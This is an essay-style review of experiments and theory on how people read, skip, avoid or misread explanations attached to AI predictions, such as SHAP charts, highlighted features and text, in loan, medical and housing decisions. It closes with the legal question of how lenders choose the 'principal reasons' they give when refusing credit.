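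Explanations can also change where people look without changing what they decide. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants saw an AI's advice about a shift plan with or without an explanation while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. With the explanation, they looked less at the plan but accepted about as much advice and were about as confident. The researchers conclude that participants read the explanation instead of checking the plan. That would be worrying if the advice were wrong. But any extra panel takes some attention from the rest of the screen, and participants may have looked at the plan less because they had already seen what they needed.

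Expertise may explain some of the variation between people, since someone who already knows what a melanoma looks like can check an explanation more easily. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and members of the public received several kinds of AI help with diagnosing skin lesions, including a bare prediction and text from a language model (Digital Health Insights, 2026). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

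### The average over many experiments

Reviews of the research suggest that explanations make little difference to performance on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. This evidence is indirect because experiments with and without explanations also differ in their tasks, participants and models. An older review, *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support and recommender systems* (2020), found conflicting results and attributed them to differences in explanation style.

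Explanations can have an average effect near zero because their benefit when the AI's advice is right offsets their harm when it is wrong, as in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. The balance depends on how often the AI is right.

In many experiments, the researchers choose the AI's accuracy. Matschak and colleagues set it at 50%, while Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles and questions that would make it 60%. Researchers often include many errors because they need enough wrong advice to study, but a hospital or bank would rarely use a model that fails so often. An average of overall accuracy across such experiments therefore partly reflects the researchers' choices. Separate results for right and wrong advice are more useful, because an organisation can weight them by how often its own model is wrong.

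## Explanations that people skip, avoid or misread

An average effect near zero can also mean that many participants never took in the explanation. Some people skip explanations they are shown, and others decline to see them. Those who do read an explanation may misunderstand it. Researchers have studied skipping by timing people, avoidance by letting them choose whether to see the explanation, and misreading by asking them to reason aloud or answer questions about a chart. In nearly all of these experiments, participants could also see the model's prediction.

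### A hidden instruction

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 participants predicted whether university students would finish their studies. After giving a first answer, they saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 73% of the time. One group got no explanation, while the others saw how much each feature mattered, either as red and green highlighting on the student's data, as a bar chart or as text. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation before giving a final answer.

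The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who saw this test, 87% failed it. The researchers first suspected that people weren't taking the task seriously, but fast answers were no worse than slow ones. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, and those that took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time, probably because easy cases need less thought.

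The hidden-instruction test probably overestimates how often people skip explanations. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

Participants took about twice as long over their final answer when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed. The researchers suggest that people look for reasons when a suggestion surprises them, much as the intensive-care doctors looked harder at unsafe advice. But disagreement slowed the group that saw no explanation by a similar proportion, so some of the extra time must have been spent reconsidering the answer. The researchers estimate that someone who takes four seconds when the AI disagrees and gives no explanation would take about 16 seconds with a text explanation. If the AI agreed,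 those times would fall to about two and nine seconds. Disagreement therefore adds about seven seconds with a text explanation and two without, which suggests that people read more of the text when the AI surprised them.

The formats that took longest also changed the most minds. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, though both estimates are very imprecise. Highlighting contained the same information but made no significant difference. Changing people's minds isn't always desirable, however. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw the text switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

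"AI explanations without recommendations" asks whether it would be better to hide the AI's suggestion. People then couldn't stop reading as soon as they saw that the AI agreed with them. But they could still ignore the explanation and decide from the file, as many of Le and colleagues' participants did when they judged house prices.

### Choosing not to know

People may skip an explanation out of haste, but they sometimes have a reason to avoid it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender issuing real $10,000 loans. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that there were 2,512 participants. Participants considered pairs of unemployed borrowers, one with a predicted default risk below 10% and the other above 90%. They could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override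 it and approve both loans.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. The two figures may describe different groups, because under the plan that Chan registered as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), only about a quarter of participants would get to choose whether to see the prediction.

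The plan included several versions of the explanation. One vaguely described how the model worked. Another added SHAP values for the borrower's finances, and a third also covered race and gender. The third version could reveal that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender against them.

Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* summarizes research in which some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others could earn $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap in avoidance was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to fairness. It almost disappeared when the researchers replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, and faded when they presented the explanation as purely financial.

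Laziness is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, since reading a financial explanation takes effort too. Chan interprets it as wilful ignorance, in which people who suspect that the AI discriminates avoid checking so that they can follow its profitable advice more comfortably. But when participants saw an explanation showing that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, they were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally.

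Still, the bonus accounts for only a small part of the avoidance. More than half of participants declined the explanation, and the rate differed by about nine percentage points between the two bonus schemes. Most of those who declined would presumably have done so with a fixed bonus too, perhaps because they thought the risk scores were enough.

Another experiment removed the conflict between profit and fairness and measured how much people would pay for an explanation. In one case, the AI rated a loan as high-risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants could buy an explanation of whether the gap was the reason for the rating. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

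This news should have made the explanation more valuable. An officer who knew about the certificate could largely discount the rating if it was due to the gap, but should still take it seriously if it had another cause. Yet the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. Participants may have thought that once they knew why the borrower had been out of work, there was nothing left to explain.

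Guo and Spiess's argument for highlighting depends on people combining the highlighted facts with their private knowledge. Chan's participants did not foresee the benefit of combining them. They might still do so if the explanation appeared automatically, since a low price for an explanation shows only that people expect little from it.

### Adding up bars, or looking at the longest

A loan officer who sees signed SHAP bars could add them up to recover a hidden prediction. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found in *CoAX* that people do something very similar. Their participants saw only an explanation and had to guess what the AI had predicted, so the task tested their understanding of the model rather than the quality of their decisions about the case.

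In the first study, 20 university students reasoned aloud as they guessed an AI's predictions, such as its rating of a wine based on five features. Signed attribution bars showed whether each feature counted for or against a rating. Unsigned importance bars showed only how much a feature supported the prediction, with negative contributions set to zero.

Everyone who saw signed bars ended up roughly adding them. They often looked only at the longest bars, unless the total seemed close to zero, in which case they also considered the shorter ones. One person just judged which colour there was more of. Such shortcuts usually save time, but they can give the wrong answer. If one bar is +20 and three others are −8, −8 and −7, the longest bar is positive but the total is −3.

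Unsigned bars led to more varied reasoning. Some students focused on the features with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values. Others guessed the direction of each bar and added them up. A few looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the wine's features. One reasoned that if "vinegar taint" had a longer bar than alcohol, the wine was type 1. This is a misreading, because a feature's importance depends on its value. Another student stopped using the bars after finding that they sometimes led to wrong guesses.

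The students' remarks are also some of the most direct evidence that an explanation without a prediction can redirect attention, although they come from a few students who were trying to understand an AI. Without an explanation, the students settled on a few features and ignored the rest. With unsigned bars, their focus shifted from wine to wine, following the bars. Signed bars seem to have encouraged them to think about the total instead.

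Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran a larger study with 335 online participants, who guessed predictions about wine, forests or incomes. The researchers built a computer model of each reasoning strategy and found which one best matched each person's answers. Random guessing best matched about 14% of participants. Among the rest, adding up was the only strategy that matched people who saw signed bars. A strategy that ignored the bars best matched 22% to 35% of those who saw unsigned bars, depending on the dataset.

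These percentages are rough, because the researchers inferred each strategy from only 18 answers, and different strategies can produce the same answer. The study may underestimate how often people misread explanations, because it excluded another 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display, and an employer can't exclude staff in the same way.

Participants who had practised with explanations generally guessed the AI's predictions better than people who had never seen any, even after the explanations were removed. They had evidently learned something about the model. The study doesn't show whether they had also learned to judge wine, because it scored their answers against the AI's predictions rather than the wine's real quality.

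### Questions the chart can't answer

People also infer things that an explanation leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. One was a bar chart of how much each feature affected the model's predictions overall, unlike a SHAP chart for a single patient. Participants also saw a patient's details and the model's prediction.

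For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first could be checked against the chart, such as whether glucose was the model's most important factor, and 68% of answers to questions of this kind were right. The second went beyond the chart, such as a claim that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The correct answer to that example was "cannot infer", because the bars didn't show whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. The paper's regression implies that only about 20% of people correctly answered questions of the second kind about feature importance, fewer than would have done so by guessing.

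Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one. But some of their mistakes may have come from prior knowledge rather than misreading. Most people have heard that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes, and the model's predictions may well have reflected this. The danger is greater for a feature such as age, where people may guess the direction of the effect wrongly but just as confidently.

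Experienced professionals still need the chart explained. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular healthcare professionals, participants liked SHAP's bars and colours, but several initially found the labels and units unclear. One said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. Many also said the explanations matched their clinical experience, so a chart may reassure people who only partly understand it.

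### Accepting advice about blood products

A plain clinical explanation might help clinicians who have trouble interpreting SHAP values. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing an AI's advice, which came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice more when it included the clinical explanation than in either other format.

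Acceptance is a poor measure of whether an explanation is useful. If the AI recommends too much blood, a persuasive explanation increases acceptance and makes the decision worse. Showing that decisions improved would require a correct answer for each case and separate results for good and bad advice. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings rose and fell with acceptance in this experiment, but they don't show whether decisions improved either, because people may also be satisfied with an explanation of bad advice.

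The text format may have mattered as much as the clinical reasoning. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted the other method more, apparently mainly because they preferred text to charts. In the students' career predictions, text also changed more minds than highlighting with identical content.

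Explanations do not reliably make clinicians more receptive. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* that advice influenced healthcare providers more when it came with an explanation. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, however, adding explanations did not significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

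### What people mentioned when SHAP was on screen

An early experiment illustrates how an explanation can affect people's reasoning without improving their decisions. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studied "alerts", cases that a model flags for a person to check. Banks use such systems to look for fraud. Every participant saw the model's confidence score, so the experiment tested the effect of adding SHAP explanations to a prediction.

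In the first part, 102 undergraduates checked a model's predictions that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged each of ten cases without SHAP values and then again with them. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of five points or more. The difference may be small partly because people tend to stick to an answer they have already given.

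The second part avoided this problem by showing each case only once. Its 57 participants, most of them graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP, checked predictions of pupils' mathematics grades and wrote down their reasons. Again, SHAP made no significant difference to accuracy or to the effort people reported. But in five of the 14 cases, it seemed to affect what they wrote about.

| Fact about the pupil | SHAP value | Mentioned without SHAP | Mentioned with SHAP |
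|---|---|---|---|
| Number of absences (one pupil) | 0.08 | 2 of 20 | 11 of 29 |
| Previous failures | 0.05 | 5 of 20 | 11 of 25 |
| Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 | 8 of 27 |
| Number of absences (another pupil) | 0.04 | 3 of 30 | 8 of 22 |
| Paid maths classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 | 4 of 16 |

Weerts and colleagues conclude that large SHAP values can bring neglected facts to people's attention. They found no fact that people used without SHAP and ignored with it. Ideally, highlighting would work this way, but their method made losses harder to find than gains. They looked only at words whose frequency differed by more than about 20 percentage points, and a fact that 10% of people mention can rise by that much but can't fall by it. The result for paid maths classes is also a reason to be cautious about small samples, because their SHAP value was tiny and is unlikely to have stood out.

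Later experiments make it less likely that highlighting only adds to what people consider. Agreeableness lost nearly all its weight among Bauer and colleagues' investors while the explanations showed short bars for it. In Kornowicz's income experiment, people shown SHAP evidence named fewer features than unaided participants, but so did people shown only a prediction. CoAX also describes how people use the bars, which Weerts and colleagues could only partly infer from written reasons.

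### Readers and non-readers in one average

Highlighting can redirect the attention only of people who notice it, so its average effect depends on how many do. Suppose that one in five loan officers notices the highlights on a file, and that those officers then give missed payments 10 percentage points more weight. The average increase across all officers is only 2 points, which a small experiment would probably not detect.

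Dividing the average effect by the share of people who read the explanation would be a mistaken way to estimate its effect on readers, because those people may differ from the rest and the same person reads more when a suggestion is surprising. Randomising who sees the explanation and who gets a choice is a better method. Chan's registered plan included people who would always see it, people who never would, and people who could choose. People can still skip an explanation that is on the screen, so researchers would also need to track eye movements or test what people had taken in.

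Opposite effects can also cancel out. In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, explanations barely changed how often clinicians agreed with the model on average, but one clinician began to agree far more often and another far less. An average near zero could equally mean that explanations affected nobody, and telling these cases apart requires individual results.

When people make little use of highlights, the highlights do less harm as well as less good. An officer who ignores the yellow marks won't neglect the applicant's letter because of them. If a bank trains its officers to pay more attention to the marks, they will also be more easily misled by marks on the wrong facts.

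## Choosing which features to highlight

A bank that teaches its loan officers to rely on highlights needs to highlight the right facts. Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to describe a model's output, so the features with the longest SHAP bars, though an obvious choice, may not be the ones a particular reader needs. Guo and Spiess ask which few facts would lead someone with limited time to the best decision. The answer depends partly on what that person infers from the facts the software leaves out.

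### Two ways to read a short list

In Guo and Spiess's theory, an algorithm has access to every feature of a case and reveals at most k of them, with their values. The reader sees nothing else, guesses the rest and then decides. The theory assumes that the reader wants the same outcome as the algorithm's designer and knows how common each combination of features is.

Suppose the software shows an officer only an applicant's income. A *naive* reader assumes that everything else about the applicant is typical for someone with that income. A *sophisticated* reader also considers why the software picked income. If the software normally shows missed payments whenever there are any, this reader infers that the applicant probably has none.

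In symbols, X is the full set of features, I is the set the software reveals, X_I is their values, and σ is the rule for choosing them. The two readers form these beliefs about the case:

naive: P(X | X_I)

sophisticated: P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I)

The extra condition, σ(X) = I, means that the rule chose these features for this case. Only the sophisticated reader needs to know the rule. Guo and Spiess expect real people to be a mixture of the two. A radiologist who takes the lack of a mark as a sign of healthy tissue is reading in the sophisticated way.

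### Nine missed payments or none

Guo and Spiess's first example has two unnamed features, which can be illustrated with a loan. The first is the number of guarantors, which is 0 or 1, and the second is the number of missed payments, which is 0 or 9. All four combinations are equally likely, and the software can reveal only one of the two numbers. It reveals the number of guarantors if their sum is odd and the number of missed payments if it is even.

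| Guarantors | Missed payments | What the software reveals | Naive guess at the other number | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 missed payments | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 guarantor | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 guarantors | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 missed payments | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A sophisticated reader makes no errors. On seeing "1 guarantor", this reader knows that the total is odd and therefore that there are no missed payments. A naive reader guesses the average for the hidden number and has a mean squared error of 10.25. The best rule for naive readers is to reveal the missed payments every time, which reduces their error to 0.25.

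A designer can also make the opposite mistake and choose for naive readers when the actual readers are sophisticated. In a second example, both features are either 0 or 9, and a well-chosen rule again lets sophisticated readers work out both values. If the designer always reveals the same feature instead, their mean squared error is 20.25. They miss a possible gain but do no worse than naive readers. Because sophisticated readers do at least as well as naive ones under any rule in examples like these, a designer who doesn't know who will be reading can limit the possible error by choosing for the naive reader.

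### Finding a good selection

Choosing features for a naive reader is simple in principle. For each case, the software tries every permitted set of features, works out what the reader would conclude from each, and keeps the set that leads to the smallest loss. With 43 features and a limit of three per set, there are 13,288 sets to try.

When the reader is sophisticated, the designer has to choose what to highlight for all possible cases together. Such a reader interprets "0 guarantors" based on which other applicants would get the same message, so changing the rule for one applicant changes what the reader infers about others. The designer therefore has to group the cases by message so that those in each group are as similar as possible.

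Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best highlighting rule is NP-hard, even if every feature has only two values and the software can reveal just one feature. No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays fast as the problems grow. The proof starts from a clustering problem already known to be NP-hard, which is to divide a set of points into two groups so that the points lie as close as possible to the centre of their group. Guo and Spiess turn each point into a case and add extra cases that use up all but two of the messages. The best highlighting rule must then divide the points between the two remaining messages, and this division solves the clustering problem. Any fast method for finding the best rule would therefore solve the clustering problem quickly too.

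Even for naive readers, trying every set becomes impractical as the limit rises. There are almost two billion ways to choose ten features from 43. Guo and Spiess's *greedy* method avoids the full search. It starts with nothing revealed, tests each feature in turn, and adds the one that most reduces the reader's loss in this case. It then repeats the test with the remaining features, and stops when it reaches the limit or when no single addition would reduce the loss.

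Revealing another feature can fail to help because true information sometimes makes a reader's estimates less accurate. Suppose two warning signs never occur together, and an applicant is equally likely to have the first, the second or neither. With no information, a reader gives each sign a probability of one third. If the applicant has neither sign, learning that the first is absent makes the reader raise the probability of the second to one half, which is further from the truth, and the total squared error rises from 0.22 to 0.25. The greedy method therefore reveals nothing about this applicant. This is a mistake if the limit is two features, because revealing both absences would reduce the error to zero.

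### Surprising facts and fixed lists

The simplest alternative to choosing features case by case is to show the same ones every time. Suppose a doctor has time to read five of a patient's 100 test results, and each result is abnormal in 10% of patients, independently of the others. If the software shows the same five tests for every patient, the results will mostly be normal, as the doctor expected. Software that instead picks the five results that differ most from what the doctor would expect will show five abnormal results for most patients.

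If a patient has ten abnormal results, a doctor who has seen none of the results and gives each a 10% chance of being abnormal has a total squared error of 9. Revealing a fixed list of results reduces the error to 8.55 on average, while revealing five of the abnormal results reduces it to 4.95. A sophisticated doctor, who knows that the software goes through the results in a set order and reveals the first five abnormal ones, can infer that any result it passed over is normal, which reduces the error to about 4.5.

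Guo and Spiess prove that when features are independent and each has two possible values, revealing the most surprising ones is the best rule for a naive reader who wants to reconstruct the whole file. But few decisions require reconstructing the whole file, and some surprising features, such as a patient's rare eye colour, don't affect treatment. Features are also seldom independent, since one abnormal result often makes another more likely.

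### Ten facts about a house

Guo and Spiess compared several rules for choosing which features to highlight, using survey data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. The software revealed some of 43 features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, and a simulated naive reader estimated the home's value and the hidden features. Half of the loss depended on the error in the estimated value and half on the errors in the estimated features, with more weight on features that matter more to the price. The loss is scaled so that it equals 1 for a reader who sees no features.

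| Features revealed | Same list for every home | Biggest surprises | Greedy choice for each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

With ten features, the greedy choice cut the loss by 58% compared with the fixed list and also did better than revealing all 43. When Guo and Spiess removed the limit but let the method stop early, it revealed 25 features for the median home and the loss fell to 0.13. Revealing the biggest surprises was less useful than the fixed list at every length reported, because that rule ignores how features relate to each other and to the price.

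Guo and Spiess attribute the advantage over full disclosure to weakly relevant features, which can add noise to the reader's estimate. But the greedy method also chose features by checking the reader's estimate against the home's recorded value, which a real system wouldn't have. If a home was worth more than its features suggested, the software could reveal the large floor area and leave out facts that would have lowered the estimate. The selection therefore gave the reader information about the price that the 43 features don't contain, which helps explain how showing ten of them could work better than showing them all.

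A bank doesn't know in advance whether an applicant will default, so its software could only highlight facts that bring the officer's estimate closer to a predicted risk. When the prediction is wrong, those facts would lead the officer towards the error. The highlighting would again convey a prediction indirectly, and could be as one-sided as the clinical highlights that Jethani and colleagues criticise. The comparison with the fixed list has the same problem, and the exercise doesn't show how much of the 58% would remain if the software didn't have the recorded values.

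No people took part in this study either. The simulated reader updated its estimates of dozens of features by exact calculation, which people don't do in their heads. Guo and Spiess also simulated sophisticated readers, who draw conclusions from which features the software chose to show. On artificial homes generated from the theory's own assumptions, these readers had a lower loss than naive ones when they saw three greedily chosen features (0.23 compared with 0.27). On the real homes, their loss was slightly higher than that of the naive readers (0.26 compared with 0.25). Guo and Spiess attribute this to the difference between the assumed housing market and the real one. Drawing conclusions from the software's choices can therefore backfire if the reader is wrong about what is normal.

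The biggest difference from practice is that real users can often see the features the software didn't highlight. An officer who has the whole file open and plenty of time doesn't have to infer what the other facts are. The calculated gains apply to an officer who reads only the highlighted facts, and this officer is also the most likely to miss the applicant's letter.

### Two copies of one fact

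When several features record much the same fact, SHAP's ranking can be a poor guide to which features to show the reader. Suppose a bank's screen shows the two largest contributions to an applicant's risk. The bank then adds a credit bureau's record of missed payments, which is identical to its own.

| Feature | Contribution with one record (points) | Contribution with two records (points) |
|---|---|---|
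| Missed payments, bank's record | 24 | 12 |
| Missed payments, bureau's record | – | 12 |
| High rent | 15 | 15 |
| Short time in job | 14 | 14 |

In the Shapley calculation, whichever record of missed payments is added first gets all 24 points and the other gets none, so each averages 12 across all orderings. The prediction hasn't changed, and missed payments still matter most, but the officer's screen now shows only rent and time in the job.

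*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) works through a case in which *d* identical variables each receive 1/*d* of the credit, so an important fact seems almost unimportant when many variables record it. Similar features can have the same effect to a lesser degree. A less important feature may rank above a more important one just because nothing else in the data resembles it, as *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes.

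In practice, how the credit divides depends on the model as well as the data. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) reports tests that added one exact copy of each feature used by a malware detector. In theory, the original features should have lost half of their credit. In a model built with XGBoost, some groups of features lost more than 80%, while others lost little or briefly gained. Because each feature and its copy were identical, small accidents of training determined which one the model used.

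Wan and colleagues warn that if a model includes several features that depend on a protected attribute, those features can push the attribute down the ranking. This matters for screens like the one in the employment trial, which showed six of 95 features. A counsellor might see a few features affected by a jobseeker's age but not age itself, and fail to notice how much the prediction depends on age.

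One remedy is to treat related features as one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses a method that explains credit refusals by grouping features into factors and naming the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. The Shapley value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values (*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, 2026), so adding up the individual features' bars is not always enough.

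Suppose missed payments add 24 points to the risk, but only in combination with high rent. With two copies of the payment record, each copy gets 4 points and rent gets 16. If the bank combines the copies before it runs the calculation, missed payments and rent get 12 points each. Adding the two copies' separate scores would have given missed payments only 8. The formula also can't determine which features belong together, so someone has to decide.

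Related features can also cause the opposite problem, by filling a short list with repetition. When Guo and Spiess ranked housing features by how useful each was alone, the list soon filled with floor area, bathrooms, total rooms and bedrooms. The top three features on this list gave a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for three features chosen by a method that accounted for those already selected. Shapley values don't reliably prevent such repetition. *MinShap* (2026) shows that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known.

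### Facts the reader already knows

A feature that contributes a lot to a prediction may also be one the doctor already knows about. If a patient is 85, age might add more to the predicted risk of death than anything else in the record, but the doctor already knows the patient is old. An unusual potassium result that adds only three points could be more useful to highlight if the doctor had overlooked it. SHAP would give age the longer bar because its calculation ignores what the doctor knows.

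*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes a way to find the neglected facts. Suppose an ideal decision-maker sees only what doctors decided in past cases. If adding the potassium results would greatly improve this person's decisions, the doctors can't have been making full use of those results. If adding age would bring no improvement, the doctors' decisions already reflect it. An explanation could then highlight signals that the AI has used and people have not.

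*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into ILIV-SHAP, a version of SHAP that emphasises information that complements the person's own judgement. In an experiment, AI predictions with ILIV-SHAP reduced people's errors, compared with deciding without AI, by more than the same kind of predictions with ordinary SHAP. Participants saw a prediction alongside the explanation, so the result doesn't show that better-chosen highlights would help without a prediction. The method also needs records of decisions made without AI, and these show what people generally overlook, which may differ from what a particular doctor overlooks.

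Known facts are sometimes worth highlighting, because a doctor, for example, can know a patient's age and still underestimate how much it matters. Guo and Spiess's theory leaves out this possibility because it assumes readers already know how features are related and lack only the facts of the case. The investors in Bauer and colleagues' study, by contrast, could see all ten facts about a borrower, and the bars changed their view of which ones were important.

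*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) models people who are still learning which features matter. An AI chooses which medical tests a doctor will see for each patient, and the doctor learns how important a test is only by seeing its results and then the outcome. If the AI always chooses chest X-rays and blood cultures for suspected pneumonia, the doctor never learns how much weight to give oxygen levels. The doctor may still guess a patient's oxygen level from the other results, and will then misjudge what it means.

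The researchers prove that showing the same tests every time can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy when the tests are correlated. The best policy varies the tests at first, so that the doctor can learn, and later settles on a fixed set. In the simplest version, the AI can show one of two equally important tests at a time. If each viewing halves the doctor's error about a test's importance, and each case counts 1% less than the one before, alternating between the tests is better than always showing the same one whenever their correlation is above about 0.12, which is weak.

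This need not conflict with Guo and Spiess's preference for a different selection in each case, because the two theories describe different situations. Guan and colleagues' AI chooses tests before anyone knows the results, whereas Guo and Spiess's algorithm reads the whole file first and can highlight whatever is unusual about it. An organisation might want varied examples while staff are learning and case-specific highlights once they know what the features mean.

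### Telling people what the model doesn't know

The reader's private knowledge also complicates the choice. Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for sophisticated readers with no private knowledge is also the safest rule when the designer doesn't know what such readers know. Extra knowledge can only reduce their expected error, so the reader with none is the worst case. The proof doesn't extend to naive readers. The safest rule isn't necessarily the most helpful one, since it may use several of its few highlights on things the reader already knows.

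A simpler approach is to tell people which features the model uses and let them work out what is missing. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested this with online participants who predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in view. The researchers suspected that people combine the two predictions in the same proportions every time:

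final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

with the same *w* for every product, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas and a shop manager predicts 140. If *w* is one half, the manager settles on 120. That is probably too low if the manager knows about a local festival that isn't in the data. If the manager's 140 is just a less accurate reading of the same sales history, 120 is too high and a prediction near 100 would have been better. In the experiment, people did tend to use a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

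In a second experiment, telling participants which features the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it worked. A manager who knows that the algorithm uses last month's sales but not local events has a reason to adjust only for the festival. In a third experiment, participants were encouraged to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and error fell by 34%.

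These are large improvements for such a simple explanation. A list of inputs has no numbers for a particular case, so it can't exaggerate one fact about a borrower, as the LIME bars did with competitiveness. It directs attention to information the model lacks, which highlighting can't do because software can only mark facts it has. Grimon and Mills's child-protection workers also knew what kinds of information their risk score left out. However, Balakrishnan and colleagues' participants always had a prediction to adjust, and people who aren't shown one might use a list of inputs quite differently.

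### The power to choose the reasons

Guo and Spiess prefer highlights to summaries written by a language model partly because a summary may contain invented facts, while a highlight shows a value, such as income, as it appears in the file. They acknowledge that a designer with other aims could still deceive people by leaving out the most relevant facts. Such a designer would not need to fabricate anything, unlike Li and Yin, who fabricated attributions to make people's decisions less fair.

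*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines US credit decisions, where the power to choose which features to highlight has a long legal history. When a lender refuses credit, the law requires it to give the applicant the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Neither the statutes nor the regulations define precisely what makes a reason "principal". The official guidance suggests comparing the applicant's score on each factor with either the average for people who only just qualified or the average for all applicants.

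The two methods can lead to different reasons. Imagine an applicant with these scores:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| Length of employment | 12 | 20 | 21 |

The applicant falls furthest short on length of employment when compared with people who just qualified (8 points, against 4 for income), but on income when compared with all applicants (15 points, against 9 for length of employment). A lender giving only one reason could truthfully give either. The notice also doesn't have to say whether a value was too high or too low, so it can list just "length of employment" and leave the applicant with the same problem as someone looking at an unsigned highlight.

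A third option is to name the features that would be easiest to change. This is more useful to someone who plans to apply again, but it can hide that the decision depended mainly on something the person can't change, such as race. Barocas and colleagues also point out that lenders usually set an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend. An explanation of how to qualify has to assume some rate, and the lender could choose the most profitable one. They conclude that partial explanations, which are supposed to return some power to the applicant, also give the lender a new kind of power.

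Disclosing more would limit this power, but lenders want to protect their models, and few applicants could use a list of several hundred features. The conflict is less severe inside the bank, because a loan officer can have the complete file as well as the highlights and can look up a fact that the software didn't highlight, while the applicant has only the reasons in the letter. But the complete file helps only if the officer has time to open it and some reason to suspect that the highlights are incomplete.
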